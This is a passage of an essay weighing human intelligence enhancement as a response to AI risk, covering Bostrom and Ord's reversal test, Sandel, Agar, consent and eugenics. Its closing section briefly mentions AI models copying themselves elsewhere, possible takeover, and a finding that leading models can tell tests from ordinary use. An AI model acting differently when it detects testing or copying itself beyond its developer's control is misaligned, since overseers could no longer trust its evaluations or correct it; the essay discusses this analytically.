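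Some of the people made more intelligent would probably work on AI. Benson-Tilsen's own list of objections includes several reasons why they might advance dangerous AI faster than alignment. People who make AI more capable can run many experiments in parallel and see what works, while alignment researchers may not encounter the most important problems until a dangerous system exists. He also expects enhancement to help exploratory research more than huge training runs, because exploratory research depends more on difficult ideas. Regulators would find it much harder to detect a few theorists doing such research on ordinary computers than a large data centre.

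Enhancement might not help even if it sped up alignment research as much as AI development. Suppose that at today's pace dangerous AI is 20 years away and a solution to alignment is 40 years away. If enhanced researchers doubled the pace of both, dangerous AI would arrive in 10 years and the solution in 20, which would still be too late. This is a good argument for the pause that Yudkowsky and Soares demand, and a reason not to assume that enhancement would help without one.

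### Small gains or large ones

Benson-Tilsen would put most research money into methods that could add well over 30 IQ points. He suspects that raising someone's IQ from 130 to 160 benefits the world much more than raising it from 100 to 130, though he admits this needs evidence. He also thinks small gains are not much easier to achieve than large ones, because the hard part is finding something that improves general ability at all, and a method that does so slightly could probably be strengthened. By contrast, stimulants and better sleep soon reach a limit, and small effects are difficult to measure or to sell to the public.

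The bell curve supports part of his argument. Suppose a tenth of the population, chosen at random, gained 7.5 IQ points. The number of people above 160 would rise by a factor of about 1.6. If only one person in a hundred gained 45 points, it would rise by a factor of about 51. Even if everyone used the weaker method, the factor would be only about 7.

But small gains might compound. Researchers who became slightly cleverer could find the next improvement sooner, and the gains from methods that work in different ways might add together. Suppose each improvement adds 5 points and the first takes five years to develop. Six of them would take 30 years at a constant pace, or about 24 if each made research 10 per cent faster. That would be useful but hardly an intelligence explosion, and it assumes that adults can use every improvement.

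The evidence from schooling, iodine and lead also suggests that small gains are worth pursuing. These gains were real and reached huge numbers of people, even though nobody could extend them indefinitely. Benson-Tilsen's priorities make sense if the only goal is to produce a few exceptional researchers, but a government that wants better doctors, voters and engineers has more reason to start with whatever works now.

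### The reversal test

Philosophers have debated the wider question for decades, usually imagining a safe and affordable method. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspect that many objections to cognitive enhancement come from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. In one experiment they describe, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar. When offered a swap, about 90 per cent kept what they had.

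Their test asks anyone who opposes raising intelligence whether lowering it would be good. Most people say no. Let $G(\lambda)$ be how well society does when average ability is $\lambda$. Someone who opposes a small change of size $\varepsilon$ in either direction must believe that

$$G(\lambda-\varepsilon) < G(\lambda) > G(\lambda+\varepsilon)$$

This would mean that today's level is better than anything close to it. That would be a remarkable coincidence, so Bostrom and Ord ask for a reason to believe it. Sometimes there is a good one. Making everyone 10 centimetres taller, for example, would bring no obvious benefit and would require replacing many doors.

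An opponent of raising intelligence might object to the work of adapting to it, since schools, for example, would need new lessons. Bostrom and Ord reply that people would do this work only once, while the benefits would last. An opponent might also fear unknown risks. Bostrom and Ord answer that a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, could not have foreseen benefits such as music or medicine when debating whether to become as intelligent as us. They add that greater intelligence could help people deal with other dangers.

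A second version of the test deals with several objections at once. Suppose a poison in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage, and a permanent gene therapy would exactly offset it. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so everyone will become cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that if it is good for people to end up cleverer in this way, it should also be good to make them cleverer with the therapy when there was never any poison.

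This is a strong argument against the view that today's average is ideal. But Bostrom and Ord say that the test gives a less definite answer for very large changes, because a good stopping point is more likely to lie in a wide range than in a narrow one. It therefore does little to support a gain of 7 standard deviations. The test also covers only consequences, so it does not settle whether a method violates someone's rights.

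Benson-Tilsen applies the test to AI, arguing that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, so making them more intelligent probably would. His premise is doubtful, because a slightly less intelligent species might have taken another century to invent computers, giving it longer to prepare. Someone can therefore oppose enhancement because of the risk from AI and still pass the test.

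### Benefits for everyone, or only for the rich?

Some advantages of intelligence depend on rank, so raising everyone's intelligence by the same amount would not increase them. An extra 5 points will not help a student win a scholarship if every other applicant has gained 5 too. Bostrom and Ord quote the bioethicist Søren Holm, who asked what status Eton, Oxford and Cambridge would have if everyone could go there.

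The philosopher Allen Buchanan replies that enhancements can make people more productive, so one person's gain need not be another's loss. The Dish's *Enhancing The World* (2012) quotes him comparing enhancement with literacy. The only literate person in the world would have some advantages but almost nothing to read. Buchanan concludes that governments may have the same interest in enhancement as in education.

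He is right that intelligence is more than a competitive advantage. A patient benefits from a better surgeon even if all surgeons have improved. But higher productivity doesn't determine who receives the benefits, and it can increase the output of weapons as well as medicines. Haiden (2022), in *Regulating Human Enhancement Technologies*, thinks rivalry between states is the strongest force behind enhancement. A government that wants a more capable workforce than its rivals might press people to accept risks they would otherwise refuse.

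Access may also be unequal. The sociologist Sam Trejo warns in Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* that differences between rich and poor Americans could become biological. One round of IVF costs tens of thousands of dollars, and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, doesn't cover it.

The size of the gain matters a great deal. Suppose only the richest tenth of the population use a method, and their IQs would otherwise be distributed like everyone else's. If they gained 3 points, about what embryo selection now offers, they would make up 17 per cent of people with IQs above 145. If they gained 30 points, they would make up 93 per cent.

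Bostrom and Ord ask whether critics would welcome slight brain damage among the rich, or would have preferred nobody to learn to read until everyone could. These comparisons show that inequality is not always enough reason to forbid something. They are less persuasive when a small group could use its advantage to keep others from catching up. Public funding would be a better response than a ban if it came early enough.

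### Mastery and gratitude

In *The Case Against Perfection* (2004), the Harvard political philosopher Michael Sandel objects to enhancement even if it is safe and fair. He thinks people who try to design their children are seeking a mastery over nature that leaves no room for gratitude. In his view, loving parents accept their children as gifts rather than as products of their own will.

Bierma writes in *The Case For and Against Perfection* that Sandel chiefly fears a loss of humility, an excess of responsibility and a decline in solidarity. If parents could choose a child's talents, other people might blame them for choosing badly. Successful people might feel less obligation to the less lucky if they credited their abilities to their parents' good planning rather than to luck.

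The philosopher Frances Kamm argued against Sandel in 2005 that before a child exists, parents have no particular person to accept or reject. They can hope for certain qualities and still love whatever child they have, much as someone can look for a kind partner and later love that partner despite a bad temper. This is a better reply than the common one, that parents already try to shape their children through schools and music lessons. Sandel criticises pushy parenting too, so he is consistent, and Bostrom and Ord accept that his view may pass their test.

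Sandel identifies a real danger in how some parents might behave, especially after paying a company for a clever child who turns out to be average. That will happen often, because genetic scores are poor predictors of the outcome for any one child. But his argument does not show that everyone who chooses enhancement has the wrong attitude, and it hardly applies to an adult who wants to understand more physics.

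### How far is too far?

In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), the philosopher Nicholas Agar supports moderate enhancement, which leaves abilities within or close to the range humans already have, but opposes radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond it. He thinks radically enhanced people could lose touch with the relationships and activities that give human lives much of their value. By this standard, raising an average person's IQ by 30 points would be moderate, while Benson-Tilsen's target of 7 standard deviations would probably be radical.

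Bostrom and Ord accept that a very large change might turn an adult into a different person, which could be bad for the original. But they note that children also change enormously as they grow up, and nobody regards this as a tragedy. Agar could answer that children grow into a world of adults much like them, whereas a radically enhanced person might have no equals. Someone born with extraordinary ability would have no earlier self to lose, but could be just as lonely as an enhanced adult.

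Nobody can say exactly where moderate enhancement ends, but the boundary is still useful as advice about how to proceed. If scientists raised ability in small steps, they could see how people fared before going further.

### Should better morals come first?

In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that human morality evolved in small groups and makes people care too little about strangers and distant generations. They also point out that causing great harm is generally easier than doing great good. They worry that greater intelligence would give more people the means to cause a catastrophe, so they want research on moral enhancement, such as ways to strengthen altruism and a sense of justice.

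Suppose that making a terrible weapon takes an IQ of 160, and that one person in a million would use it. Of the roughly 250,000 people now above that level, we would expect 0.25 to use the weapon. If everyone gained 30 points, about 180 million people would be above it, and we would expect 180 of them to use the weapon. Real attackers also need money, skill and materials, but the danger grows with the number of capable people even if nobody's character gets worse.

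A gain in intelligence that produced more potential attackers would also produce far more people who could work on defences, such as vaccine designers and detectives, though defence may be harder than attack. No one has a reliable method of moral enhancement. An early experiment suggested that the hormone oxytocin made people more trusting, but a larger attempt to repeat the result failed, and trusting people are not necessarily moral.

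The philosopher John Harris objects that directly altering people's motives could take away their freedom to do wrong, and that better reasoning is one of the best ways to improve morality. Persson and Savulescu answer that naturally kind people are no less free than cruel ones. Benson-Tilsen partly agrees with Harris, because judging well and improving society's values are difficult mental tasks. But his list of objections includes the example of a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. That example supports Persson and Savulescu's concern, but it doesn't show that moral enhancement has to come first. If nobody can achieve moral enhancement, requiring it first amounts to a ban on cognitive enhancement.

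### Choosing for a child and choosing for oneself

Adults can weigh the risks of a drug or an implant before accepting it, and they live with the result themselves, but a child cannot consent to genetic changes made before birth. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects to genetic enhancement partly for this reason. Children can reject their parents' religion when they grow up, but they cannot reject the genes their parents chose for them.

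Nobody consents to their genes, so lack of consent alone can't make genetic enhancement wrong. Parents also influence future children when they choose a partner or delay pregnancy. The consent objection is stronger against choices that push a child towards one kind of life, such as a career in basketball, than against raising general intelligence, which is useful in most lives.

It also matters whether parents select an embryo or have one edited. A child born from a selected embryo cannot say she would have been better off if her parents had chosen another, because she would not have existed. A child harmed by editing has a much clearer complaint, because she might have escaped the harm if the doctors had left her embryo alone. This is a reason to demand far stronger evidence of safety for editing than for selection.

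Disability rights scholars such as Adrienne Asch criticise embryo selection itself. They argue that parents who reject an embryo because of one trait treat that trait as the whole person, and suggest that people who have it are less welcome. Defenders reply that a woman who takes folic acid to prevent spina bifida does not insult people who have it. But folic acid protects a child, whereas selection decides which child will exist. People with intellectual disabilities have particular reason to worry about a society that ranks embryos by predicted IQ. Trejo expects that children born without selection could also face stigma, even though the scores are unreliable. Legal protection and generous support could reduce this harm, but perhaps not remove it.

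Savulescu thinks parents should select the child they expect to have the best life, but few laws reflect that view. Trejo says that Britain, Germany and France ban polygenic embryo selection, though with loopholes, and that the United States regulates it little.

A further problem with enhancing people first is that it would create children partly to do a job. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a "crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses" helping humanity through the arrival of superintelligence, but those children might prefer other work, such as writing novels. The most serious accusation is eugenics, which Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* makes in its title. A voluntary programme would be very different from forced sterilisation, but its organisers could still come to value people mainly for their usefulness. To avoid this, they would have to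 leave the children free to refuse the task and accept that many would.

Adults can refuse enhancement, so objections to enhancing them mainly concern pressure and side effects on others. If most surgeons at a hospital took a drug that let them operate for longer, a colleague who declined might lose her job, though employment law could protect her. A child cannot refuse genetic enhancement before birth, and no law can give her back the genes she would otherwise have had.

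### The same questions for machines

People building more capable AI face similar moral questions, but the answers differ:

| Question | An adult's enhancement | A child's genes | A more capable AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The person | Parents and doctors | Mostly companies, within the law |
| Who bears the risk? | Mainly the person | Mainly the child, and perhaps descendants | Potentially everyone |
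| Can anyone undo it? | Sometimes, for example by stopping a drug | Not at present | Yes, while the developer controls every copy |
| How can others check values? | Past conduct and continuing contact | Only as the child grows up | Tests and examination of the system's internal workings |

Building more intelligent machines also raises a problem of consent, because a few executives can decide to build a system that puts millions of people at risk without asking any of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that whoever controls superintelligence might take over, even if the system does exactly what they want. A group of enhanced people could also try to take over, but they could not copy themselves as software can.

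Developers can undo a mistake more easily than parents can, at least at first. They can withdraw a model or return to an earlier version without killing a person, unless the model had become one. They lose this advantage once other people have downloaded the model or it has copied itself elsewhere. Parents can't remove a bad genetic change from a child, but the change spreads only when people have children, so others have decades to notice the harm.

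A laboratory can test the same model in a million situations, which nobody could do with a person. It can also look inside the model, although researchers understand only part of what they find. But Joe Needham and his colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often tell a test from ordinary use, so a model that behaves well in a test may not do so outside it. People can deceive examiners too, but we can also judge them by long acquaintance and by what we know of human needs and fears, whereas a machine that sounds humane may have learned only how humane people talk.
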